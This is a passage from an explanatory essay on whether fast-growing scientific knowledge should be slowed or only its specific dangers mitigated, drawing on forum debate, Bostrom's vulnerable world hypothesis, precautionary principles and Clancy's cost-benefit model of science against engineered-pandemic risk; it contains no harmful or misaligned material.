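# Should fast-growing knowledge be slowed, or only its specific dangers reduced?

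## The question, the options and the terms

Scientific and technical knowledge has grown for centuries, and each addition makes some later ones easier. Better lenses made it possible to see microbes, for example, and the study of microbes led to new vaccines. A knowledge explosion is growth that speeds up because new knowledge helps to produce more. The same growth has produced nuclear weapons, and it may produce other technologies as powerful. People who study catastrophic risk disagree about how to respond. Some would let research continue at full speed and act against each dangerous product. Others think the pace itself is the problem, and would slow the most hazardous fields or even the growth of knowledge as a whole.

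### The disagreement

Two commenters debated these positions in 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, after 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, posted a summary of its profile of the risks from AI. Phil Tanny wrote, in *All of Phil Tanny's Comments + Replies*, that AI is only one of many dangers that growing knowledge will bring, and that working on it alone is like mopping up puddles while the roof leaks. Evan R. Murphy replied that AI differs from the other dangers because it multiplies the knowledge explosion, could plausibly kill everyone, and could help against the rest if it goes well.

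A commenter who signed as "alokja" then argued for leaving the growth alone. A knowledge explosion, to the extent that one is happening, could be a great thing, and alokja guessed that it makes sense to mitigate the specific threats it creates so that "we get the benefits too". Tanny agreed that the twentieth century delivered a great many benefits, but replied that it also put one person in a position to destroy civilisation within minutes. "As the scale of the emerging powers grows, the room for error shrinks," he wrote, until one bad day can erase everything gained.

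The reply rests on an argument about repeated chances. If growing knowledge keeps bringing new threats, and a single failure would undo the gains, then humanity has to handle every threat. Suppose it has a 95% chance of handling each one, independently of the others. The chance of handling ten in a row is then about 60%, and of handling twenty about 36%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses a similar worry when he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a catastrophic invention.

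The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that each new piece of knowledge adds a danger. Some discoveries reduce dangers. A vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses improves the odds against every future outbreak in that family, so the 95% need not stay constant. Alokja's position depends on such defences arriving fast enough. Tanny doubts that they can, because he thinks people are the weak point. He wrote elsewhere on the forum that knowledge grows much faster than human maturity. Much of the disagreement is about whether the capacity to manage dangers grows with knowledge or falls further behind it.

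### Is knowledge growing faster?

Both commenters largely took the knowledge explosion for granted, though alokja hedged. The longest relevant record is the count of scientific publications. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four literature databases reaching back to the seventeenth century and fitted growth curves to the cumulative total. From 1675 to 1809, the total grew by 2.87% a year, doubling about every 24 years. Annual growth rose to 5.62% between 1815 and 1881, during the Industrial Revolution, then fell to 3.78% during the depressions and world wars. Since 1952 it has been 5.08%, which doubles the total every 14 years.

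Whether that counts as speeding up depends on the measure. Under exponential growth, the yearly addition is proportional to the existing stock, so the number of new papers each year keeps rising, and by that measure science has accelerated throughout. But the percentage growth rate has not climbed steadily, and was higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the post-war record. Bornmann and colleagues also tested a curve that levels off at a ceiling, as one would expect if people and money eventually run short, but it fitted worse than the exponential. This gives some support to Tanny's view that the process has no known end, although data ending in 2018 cannot rule out a later ceiling.

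Publication counts are also a poor measure of knowledge, as Bornmann and colleagues warn. Researchers can split one finding into several papers, and more papers need not mean more usable knowledge. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that output per scientist, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen overall. This suggests that the literature grew mostly because there were more scientists. Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of progress, raised a related objection when Tanny attributed slow progress in the past to the small stock of knowledge. Crawford replied that knowledge is only one of several self-reinforcing causes of growth, and that growth would slow sharply in a society that kept all its knowledge but lost its wealth, infrastructure and institutions.

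If the supply of researchers has set the pace at which knowledge grows, AI that does research could change that pace. Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest case so far. On 6 October OpenAI released results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 major problems that OpenAI had given the model. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372, and 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Most of the results each took a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major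 math problems* (Dent, 2026).

One paper in the batch concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is that all these zeros have real part 1/2. The October paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8, the first time anyone had ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that a proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it while working with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified that both the statement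 and the proof were correct.

The October release also shows, on a small scale, new knowledge leading to more. Four other papers in it cite the zeta result. The release's answer to another famous question, whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new theorems from the same batch. But mathematics is an easy case, because it needs no laboratory animals, clinical trials or factories, and a computer can check the work. Results in mathematics make faster growth in other fields more believable, but they don't show that it has begun. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* describes earlier growth as a few great waves, set off by inventions such as the plough and the steam engine, and predicts that AI will start the next. Some forecasters think AI could compress a century of progress into a decade.

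### Five degrees of restraint

There are more options than the two the thread contrasts, mitigation and slowing. The options can be ranked by how much research they hold back.

1. No restraint leaves research to scientific interest and the market, and ordinary law deals with any harm afterwards. For example, a government lets any laboratory make any virus it likes and prosecutes only those who release one.
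2. Targeted mitigation acts against one identified danger and leaves all other research at full speed. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, check each order for sequences from known deadly viruses and ship the rest as usual.
3. Differential technological development changes the order in which technologies arrive, speeding the protective ones and delaying the dangerous ones so that protection comes first. A funder might pay for better vaccines and outbreak detection now, and postpone work that makes viruses spread more easily until both are in place.
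4. A field slowdown deliberately slows one area of research or technology. Pacing is the form of it that some people propose for AI: governments or companies limit how fast the most advanced systems gain capability, without stopping development.
5. A general slowdown deliberately slows knowledge as a whole, for example through an agreement among the major research nations to cut spending and posts in every science.

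Tanny blames the growth of knowledge in general, which suggests a remedy on the top rung, but the one concrete remedy he offered in these exchanges sits lower. He proposed stopping all funding for AI, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and similar fields until humanity has freed itself from the nuclear threat, much as parents might ask a teenager to ride a moped without crashing before they buy him a car. That would halt several fields at once but leave most of science alone. He also said he would accept a quarter of the discussion going to particular dangers if the rest went to their source. The two sides are therefore closer in practice than the leaking-roof metaphor suggests. Someone can believe that the pace of knowledge is the root cause but doubt that anyone can control it directly, and someone who defends fast science in general can still want one field held back.

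### What counts as a catastrophe

Tanny called nuclear weapons an existential threat, but explained in a footnote that he meant a possible collapse of civilisation. He thought human extinction quite unlikely, short of some astronomical event. Many writers on the subject use "existential" for something worse, and people who miss the difference can end up arguing about different things.

Civilisational collapse is the destruction of organised society, which some people survive and from which recovery may be possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A collapse from which nobody ever recovered could also be an existential catastrophe. A collapse in Tanny's sense could, in one bad day, take away medicine, electricity and stable food supplies from the people then alive and many generations after them, but their descendants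 might rebuild. An existential catastrophe would also take away every later good that people might have enjoyed. The difference matters to the choice because it is worth giving up more benefit to make a graver and more lasting loss less likely. A probability of "catastrophe" therefore means little unless its author says which of the two it refers to.

### How risk adds up over time

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Cumulative risk, H, is the integral of h(t) over all future time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−H).

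Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall. If the rate stays above any fixed level, however low, the accumulated risk H grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks to zero. If it falls fast enough, H stays finite. For example, a rate that starts at 1% a year and halves every fifty years gives an H of about 0.72 and a chance of surviving indefinitely of about 49%. Some writers think humanity is living through a "time of perils", a limited period of unusually high risk. On that view, the aim is to reach the safer period that follows with as little accumulated risk as possible, and the dispute is whether faster or slower science does that better.

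The answer depends partly on the kind of risk. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, if nuclear arsenals standing ready to fire have a 0.1% chance of causing disaster each year, the risk adds up to about 5% over fifty years and nearly 10% over a hundred. Going slower increases this risk if it delays whatever would have ended the exposure. Transition risk comes from developing or adopting a new technology, such as the first release of an engineered organism that spreads by itself. If such a step has a 2% chance of disaster, taking it in forty years instead of ten doesn't lower that chance unless people use the time to make the step safer. The same technology can bring both kinds of risk. A dangerous virus, for example, poses a transition risk when it is first made and a state risk once many people know how to make it.

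### Who has to choose

No single body controls the pace of knowledge. Research funders can choose which technologies to support first within their own budgets, without anyone's permission. Regulators can forbid or license an activity, but only inside their borders. Laboratories choose which experiments to run and whether to publish the results. Of these groups, only treaty negotiators can bind rival states, and they need those states to agree.

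Stephen McAleese, another LessWrong writer, pointed out to Tanny that states and companies judge the same technology differently, so one optimist among them is enough to build what all the others have refused to build. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse, and Tanny agreed that it was a huge obstacle. It affects broad measures most, since a general slowdown in one country leaves the knowledge to grow in the rest. It can also weaken a narrow measure, since one laboratory's refusal to publish protects little if a second laboratory finds the same thing a month later.

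Anyone who holds one of these positions has to judge how much a single error could destroy, and whether the benefits of faster science outweigh that danger. They also have to judge whether going slower would lower the risk or only spread it over more years. Targeted measures can be enough only if people can recognise the dangers before they arrive. Past cases offer evidence of what biology has achieved by restricting one danger at a time, and what physicists and cryptographers have achieved by keeping findings to themselves. Anyone who wants to slow a whole field, as some people now propose for AI, has to judge who would comply. Slowing knowledge in general raises the further questions of how much would be lost and who could enforce it. People also have to decide what evidence should trigger or end a restraint.

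## Test whether one error could erase the gains

Tanny's warning about one bad day depends on several premises, some weaker than others. *Our Relationship With Knowledge*, an essay on a web forum about progress, sets them out in order.

### The premises

Trial and error has served people well because they survived their errors. Engineers study a fallen bridge and build a better one. According to the essay, civilisation survived even the Second World War, when armies used conventional explosives without restraint, only because such explosives are too weak to destroy it.

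Nuclear weapons are different, because a large enough war might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. The author concludes that the great powers must manage their arsenals without failure every day for as long as the arsenals exist. Getting rid of them would only delay the danger, since research will produce equally powerful technologies, perhaps from AI or genetic engineering. The number of such technologies grows faster than human maturity, so eventually somebody will fail to manage one. The author wants people to refuse some knowledge, much as someone surrounded by food has to refuse some meals, but does not want research to stop.

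The premise about daily management is too strong. Most errors in handling nuclear weapons have not come close to starting a war, because several safeguards would have to fail together. An American Titan II missile once blew up in an accident without causing a nuclear explosion. People have to avoid a rare combination of failures, and they disagree about how rare it is.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) collects some estimates of the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. Lundgren's 2013 analysis of near misses gave the superpowers less than even odds of avoiding nuclear war, which implies a risk of more than 1.5% a year over 45 years. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the chance was always very low. At a risk of 1%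 a year, the world had a 48% chance of getting through the 73 years after Hiroshima without a nuclear war, and at 0.1% a year it had a 93% chance. The long peace therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

### The arithmetic of survival

The claim that somebody eventually fails is stronger when there are more threats. A threat with a 0.1% chance of causing catastrophe each year has a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century. Ten such threats, if independent, have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in that time. That chance would be lower if the threats tended to strike together, for example in the same great war.

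*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) warns that ruin becomes near certain if people keep taking even a tiny risk of it. If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, the total chance reaches one half after about 7,000 exposures. But this assumes that the risk stays roughly constant. The table compares some ways the yearly hazard might change.

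| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Ten independent threats at 0.1% each | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| A new 0.1% threat each decade, none ever removed | 58% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, falls to half after 100 years and a tenth after 900 | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 50 years | 58% | 49% | 49% |

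A world that gains a new threat every decade and a world whose hazard halves every fifty years have the same odds of surviving the first century, but very different prospects after that. Even if the hazard keeps falling, the chance of long-run survival can still shrink towards zero. In the row with the slowly falling hazard, the hazard at year t is 1% × 100/(100 + t), and the chance of surviving to year t is 100/(100 + t), which approaches zero as t grows.

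A growing number of threats does not make catastrophe certain either. If the number of dangerous technologies doubles every fifty years while better safeguards cut the risk from each to a quarter, the total hazard halves, as in the last row. The single-error argument therefore holds only if protection also falls behind. Tanny expects it to, because people mature slowly, but protection can come from vaccines, locks and treaties, which don't require people to become wiser.

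### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures possible inventions as balls in an urn to ask whether such protection would come by itself. People have drawn many white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than wise policy.

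Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is much like the present world, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

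Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. But the threshold is far below extinction, and organised society might survive such an event. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis and still think, as Tanny does, that human extinction is unlikely.

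Bostrom describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

**Easy nukes (Type-1).** Destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be eight thousand people worldwide. A weapon that is harder to make must do more damage per use to count as Type-1. A small bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not threaten civilisation, but a virus that took the same effort and killed billions could.

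In a **safe first strike (Type-2a)** scenario, a few powerful actors gain strong reasons to use the weapons they have. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because its enemy could not find all its missile submarines. If someone had invented an easy way to track submarines, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond, each side would have had good reason to attack first in a crisis.

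In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), very many people each do a little harm. He supposes that the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that emissions led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. People burning fuel for ordinary reasons would together have devastated civilisation. The single-error argument does not cover this danger, because nobody makes a decisive error.

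In a **"surprising strangelets" (Type-0)** scenario, a technology that careful people judged safe turns out to carry a hidden risk. For example, a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Before the first atomic test, scientists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a similar mistake in that calculation would have killed everyone.

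Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Past safety is only limited evidence of future safety. Suppose people began with no view about how common black balls are, and have made a thousand major inventions without drawing one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, then gives about even odds that the next thousand will include a black ball. The formula assumes that future inventions will resemble past ones, but they may be more dangerous because they are more powerful, or safer because people have better defences.

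### Inventions that change the urn

Drawing one ball from a simple urn doesn't change the others, but one invention can change how dangerous another would be. A broad vaccine, for instance, would turn some of the black balls still in the urn grey. Bostrom allows for this when he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his easy-nukes story, the vulnerability would close if people found an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage.

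Some defenders of fast progress argue that almost every dangerous invention has an antidote, and that the more inventions people make at once, the more likely the antidote is to arrive in time. The size of this benefit can be estimated with a simple model, an urn of 100 balls in which each ball is an invention, one is dangerous and another is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the danger half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes before the danger or in the same handful about 55% of the time. With ten such pairs in the urn, drawing ten at a time raises the chance that every antidote arrives in time only from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

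Speed helps more if the world can survive for a while between a danger and its antidote. At a risk of 1% a year, halving the wait from fifty years to twenty-five cuts the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Even after a vaccine is invented, it has to reach billions of people, while a virus needs to be released only once. Some dangers may have no technical antidote, and Bostrom suggests nuclear weapons could be one of them. The reply defeats the claim that a black ball must sooner or later destroy civilisation, but it doesn't show that protection will usually come first.

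### Rules that put ruin first

Nobody knows how many black balls remain, so people need a way to decide without reliable probabilities. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Taleb and colleagues reject this method wherever an action could cause ruin, a loss that rules out recovery, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune. They count the harm as infinite because it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite result, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Their rule requires whoever proposes a risky action to show with near certainty that it is safe.

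Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary rule only to harm that can spread through a whole system. A pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else, so the rule does not cover crossing the road. An accident at a nuclear power station does local damage, so they would leave small amounts of nuclear energy to ordinary risk analysis. They call for severe limits on genetically modified crops because the crops can breed with wild plants and nobody can recall them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, remarks that this example of uncertain catastrophe now looks badly out of date. A rule with no room for benefits can make people give up a great deal if they misjudge which dangers could cause ruin.

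If extinction counts as an infinite harm, expected loss also cannot rank two options that each carry some chance of it. Continuing a line of research and stopping it would both have an infinite expected loss, even if one carried a 10% chance of extinction and the other 0.01%. To prefer the smaller chance, people have to go back to comparing probabilities.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example of Gardiner's that Sunstein quotes, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B. Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions taken from the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable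 probabilities, cares little about the extra gains from the risky option, and could hardly accept its worst outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Knowledge as a whole fails the condition about gains, because people care a great deal about new medicines and cheaper energy. Sunstein similarly objects that eliminating every worst case from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and safety. A single line of research can meet the condition. Bostrom's example is using lasers to separate uranium isotopes, which could make bomb material easier to produce but would make nuclear power only slightly cheaper. Gardiner's rule supports giving up that research but gives little support to a general slowdown.

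Sunstein's own rules are more flexible. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, and partly because politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. For irreversible harms that regulators do not yet understand, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an "option" to prevent the harm later. For example, a government could pay to keep a new organism in sealed laboratories during further tests, since it can release the organism later but cannot take it back.

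In his 2024 paper, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Rough answers may be possible even without probabilities. If a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst, a ban makes little sense. If the worst case were extinction and the best were slightly cheaper electricity, a ban would be easy to defend. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance of the odds is rare, because regulators can often at least put a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%.

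The worst case can matter just as much when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on avoiding risk rather than on disliking unknown probabilities, and allows for rules that give the worst case more weight while still considering other outcomes. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further against Gardiner and denies that his principle captures people's intuitions about caution. It points instead to a handful of separate practices in navigation that nobody can rank on a single scale from weak to strong.

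### When restraint is the dangerous choice

Restraint can also lead to catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report an objection by the philosopher Neil Manson to any rule that demands precautions whenever catastrophe is merely possible. Any precaution might cause a catastrophe of its own, so such a rule forbids the precaution as well as the danger. The objection resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God as a way to avoid possible eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only out of caution.

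Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic rules out far-fetched cases, but some dangers of restraint are realistic. American war plans before the mid-1960s leaned more towards striking first in a crisis than later ones did. Many nuclear strategists believe that missile submarines made the stand-off safer, because neither side could expect to destroy the other's fleet. If they are right, freezing weapons technology in the 1950s would have kept the world at a more dangerous stage. This is uncertain, because Bostrom quotes a former American commander who said that the United States at one time knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

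Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. A halt would also leave existing weapons and natural hazards in place. Suppose it fixed the hazard at 0.1% a year, while under continued research the hazard started at 1% a year and halved every fifty years. The halted world would have better odds of survival for about the first 720 years, then worse odds that kept falling towards zero. The comparison depends on whether the hazard would keep halving, which people dispute in debates about a time of perils.

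Taleb and colleagues prefer to remove whatever creates a danger, because adding a new intervention is likely to have unforeseen effects. Cancelling a hazardous experiment fits this advice better than the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers, which a tyrant could misuse. But the advice helps less with dangers that already exist, since cancelling research does not dismantle warheads.

### If civilisation can recover

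The judgement changes if the error causes a collapse from which people later recover. The loss is then finite, so the argument from infinite harm no longer applies and the benefits of research count again. The collapse could still meet the requirement in Gardiner's rule that the outcome be one people can hardly accept. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population would mean about 1.2 billion deaths today.

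A collapse would probably not erase every gain, since survivors would keep some books, tools and skills. They might also keep the dangerous knowledge. In the grimmer version of Bostrom's easy-nukes story, wars set society back until nobody can build a bomb, but people remember how and pass it on. The danger returns once they can again make sheet glass and electric generators. Even if they forgot how to build the bomb, later physicists would rediscover it. Weapons that survived the collapse could also threaten a society that no longer knew how to make new ones.

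Recovery gives people another chance but doesn't necessarily make them safer. If organised society lasted a hundred years on average before collapsing, and each recovery took two hundred, people would live in organised society only a third of the time. If each collapse had a 90% chance of ending in recovery, they would have about a 35% chance of recovering from ten in a row. Long-run survival would still require collapses to become rarer or recovery to become more certain.

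How much risk is worth accepting depends most on whether humanity could recover. A technology that adds a 0.1% yearly chance of killing 15% of humanity causes, on average, about 1.2 million deaths a year. If it also saves two million lives a year, it saves more lives than it takes. The same chance of extinction causes an average of about eight million deaths a year, without counting anyone not yet born.

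## Weigh the value of faster science against its dangers

Science raises incomes as well as saving lives, so a fair comparison has to count both gains. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023, figures revised May 2024), Matt Clancy weighs these gains against the danger of engineered viruses. Clancy, an economist then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether a donor could do harm by making scientific institutions more effective. He left out AI, partly because a few companies set its pace, while universities still make most of the basic advances in biology.

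### One more year of science, or one year's delay

Clancy compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year and then resumes at its old pace. The pause deprives people of a year's worth of discoveries, but it also delays a dangerous period by a year. This "time of perils" starts in about 2038, when small groups become able to make viruses deadlier than any in nature. From then on, everyone has an extra chance, d, of dying each year.

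Delay helps partly because people might never go through the dangerous period. Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for anyone to predict the effects of science from past trends. Most of that 2% is the chance that AI transforms society, and the rest covers extinction from other causes and a major break in economic growth.

He introduces the model with a parent whose child is born just as the danger begins. The parent could delay the danger by a year. Without the delay, the child faces one more year at risk, with probability d of dying, and if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. If each lifetime is worth U, the expected loss is 2dU. In return, the extra year of science improves the grandchild's life by a share x through higher income and a share y through better health. The loss equals the gain when d = (x + y)/2.

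Clancy estimates that a year without science would make everyone 0.25% poorer every year after. He measures welfare by the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount, and he counts a healthy year of life as 2 units. An extra 0.25% of income adds 0.0025 units a year, so x is about 0.125%. For health, world life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of that rise, so y is about 0.26%. The break-even danger is therefore about 0.19% a year.

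Both estimates rely on a good deal of judgement. About 24% of patents cite a scientific paper directly, and Clancy credits those inventions with 30% of the value of new technology. He assumes that a year's pause in science would halve progress on them, since engineers could still develop older discoveries. He also assumes it would slow progress by a fifth on another 50% that depend on science indirectly. Together, these assumptions imply that technological progress would be a quarter slower that year. For health, studies of child mortality attribute 68% to 80% of the improvement to technical progress, but that category includes any improvement not explained by income, education and doctors. Clancy thinks the parent's break-even could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%.

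Clancy's full model adds delays. A discovery takes about 20 years to produce a technology, and he allows 74 years in all before the benefits reach the whole world. But a virus can cross borders as soon as someone makes it. With a 2% yearly chance of upheaval, benefits that arrive after 74 years count for 22% of their full value, while harms that arrive after 15 years count for 74%.

This makes the result sensitive to how soon the world changes. If the yearly chance of upheaval were 5%, the benefits would count for about 2% of their full weight and the harms for 46%. In this model, someone who expects AI to transform the world soon should therefore give the benefits much less weight, unless AI also spreads them faster.

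### What a dollar of science buys

The world spends about $357 billion a year on basic research. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar of that spending does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The benefits are very small improvements in income and health for billions of people over many decades.

The first version of the report put the return at 220, a figure Clancy also gave in a 2024 forum post, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*. That version allowed only 20 years for the benefits to arrive. Discounting them for another 54 years at 2% a year would cut 220 to about 74, so the longer delay can explain nearly all the fall.

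Even the lower figure makes improvements to science look very attractive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy imagined that spending $1 billion a year could make science 10% more effective. That would be like adding $36 billion of research, which at $70 of value per dollar would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year. He made up the 10% for the example, but a much smaller improvement would also pay for itself.

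### What the forecasters expected

To estimate the dangers, Clancy relies on forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About 170 people took part. Half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were experts on particular risks. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with people from their own half, then in mixed groups, and finally saw other groups' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

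The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Up to 89 superforecasters and only 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions about pathogens. The figure for extinction from all causes comes from the wider group of experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 10% | 0.85% | 4% |
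| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Clancy converted these into yearly risks. He adjusted for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe would change the world first, and assumed that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that worse ones short of extinction would kill 20%. Using the superforecasters' numbers, the time of perils adds 0.0021 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of death. That is equivalent to an extra pandemic every 48 years that is as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021. Using the experts' numbers, it adds 0.0385 percentage points, or one such pandemic about every two and a half years.

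The experts' estimate of added mortality is about 20 times the superforecasters'. Their estimate of extinction risk is about 140 times as high, at 1 in 4,375 a year compared with 1 in 625,000. Extinction accounts for more than half of the added mortality in the experts' forecasts because it would kill everyone, so even a small chance of it raises the average considerably.

The forecasts only weakly support the idea of a time of perils. Both groups expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to rise after 2030, but the rise was small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. They also made their forecasts before AI could do the kind of research it now does in mathematics.

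### If no virus ends civilisation

If a pandemic can kill many people but cannot end civilisation, the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers on both sets of forecasts. The extra danger would have to reach 0.13% to 0.15% a year to cancel the benefits, more than three times what the experts expected. The threshold was 0.2% to 0.5% in the first version of the report, which used a shorter delay.

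The range comes from two ways of modelling health. In the simple model, a lost year of medical progress permanently slows population growth, so the loss keeps growing and includes people who are never born. In the more realistic model, the number of births stays the same and medical gains become harder to achieve, so the loss includes only early deaths. Clancy prefers the realistic model, partly because it finds the gains from health and income to be about equal, as other economists have.

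In the realistic model, a pause benefits people alive when the danger would have begun, because it spares them a year of it. People born later spend their whole lives in the dangerous period either way, and the pause leaves them slightly poorer and less healthy.

### If a virus could end civilisation

Extinction changes the comparison because it also destroys everything that would have come later. Clancy measures that loss in years of present world welfare, each equal to the total welfare of everyone alive today over one year. He then asks how much the future beyond the present era must be worth before an extra year of danger outweighs an extra year of science.

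| Forecasts | Health model | Return on a dollar of science, before counting the lost future | Value of the future at which science breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Simple | 326 | about 91,000 years |
| Superforecasters | Realistic | about 70 | about 19,000 years |
| Experts | Simple | 239 | 472 years |
| Experts | Realistic | 48 | 95 years |

A simplified calculation, offered only as an illustration, reproduces these thresholds. Take the experts' forecasts and the realistic model.

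1. A dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 adds 1/50,000 of a unit of welfare. A return of 48 on $357 billion therefore comes to about 343 million units.
2. Eight billion people at 2 units each enjoy 16 billion units a year. The year of science is worth 0.0214 of that, or about eight days of the whole world's present welfare.
3. The extra year of danger costs 0.02286% of the value of the future. The two are equal when the future is worth 0.0214/0.0002286, or about 94 years.

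Clancy's table lists 95 because his formula allows for the chance that humanity would die out before reaching that future anyway. The same steps give 467 years for the experts with the simple model, compared with 472 in the table, and about 19,500 years for the superforecasters with the realistic model, compared with 19,000. The threshold of about 400 years in the first version of the report came from the experts' forecasts and the realistic model with the shorter delay.

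Most people would probably value the future at more than 95 years of present welfare, so the realistic model favours delay under the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' threshold is harder to reach. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If people in the future were ten times richer, each future year would count about 2.2 times as much as one today, and about 9,000 years would reach the threshold.

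These thresholds cover only one danger, but Tanny worries about all the dangers that knowledge brings. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, a hundred times their figure for engineered pathogens. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.013% a year. If an extra year of science brought all of that risk forward by a year, the break-even would fall from 19,000 years to about 240. This is an upper limit on the effect, because some of the risk comes from existing nuclear weapons and some from AI that companies would develop anyway. Still, the superforecasters' low estimate for engineered pathogens is not enough to establish that faster science in general is worth its dangers.

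### Which forecasters to believe

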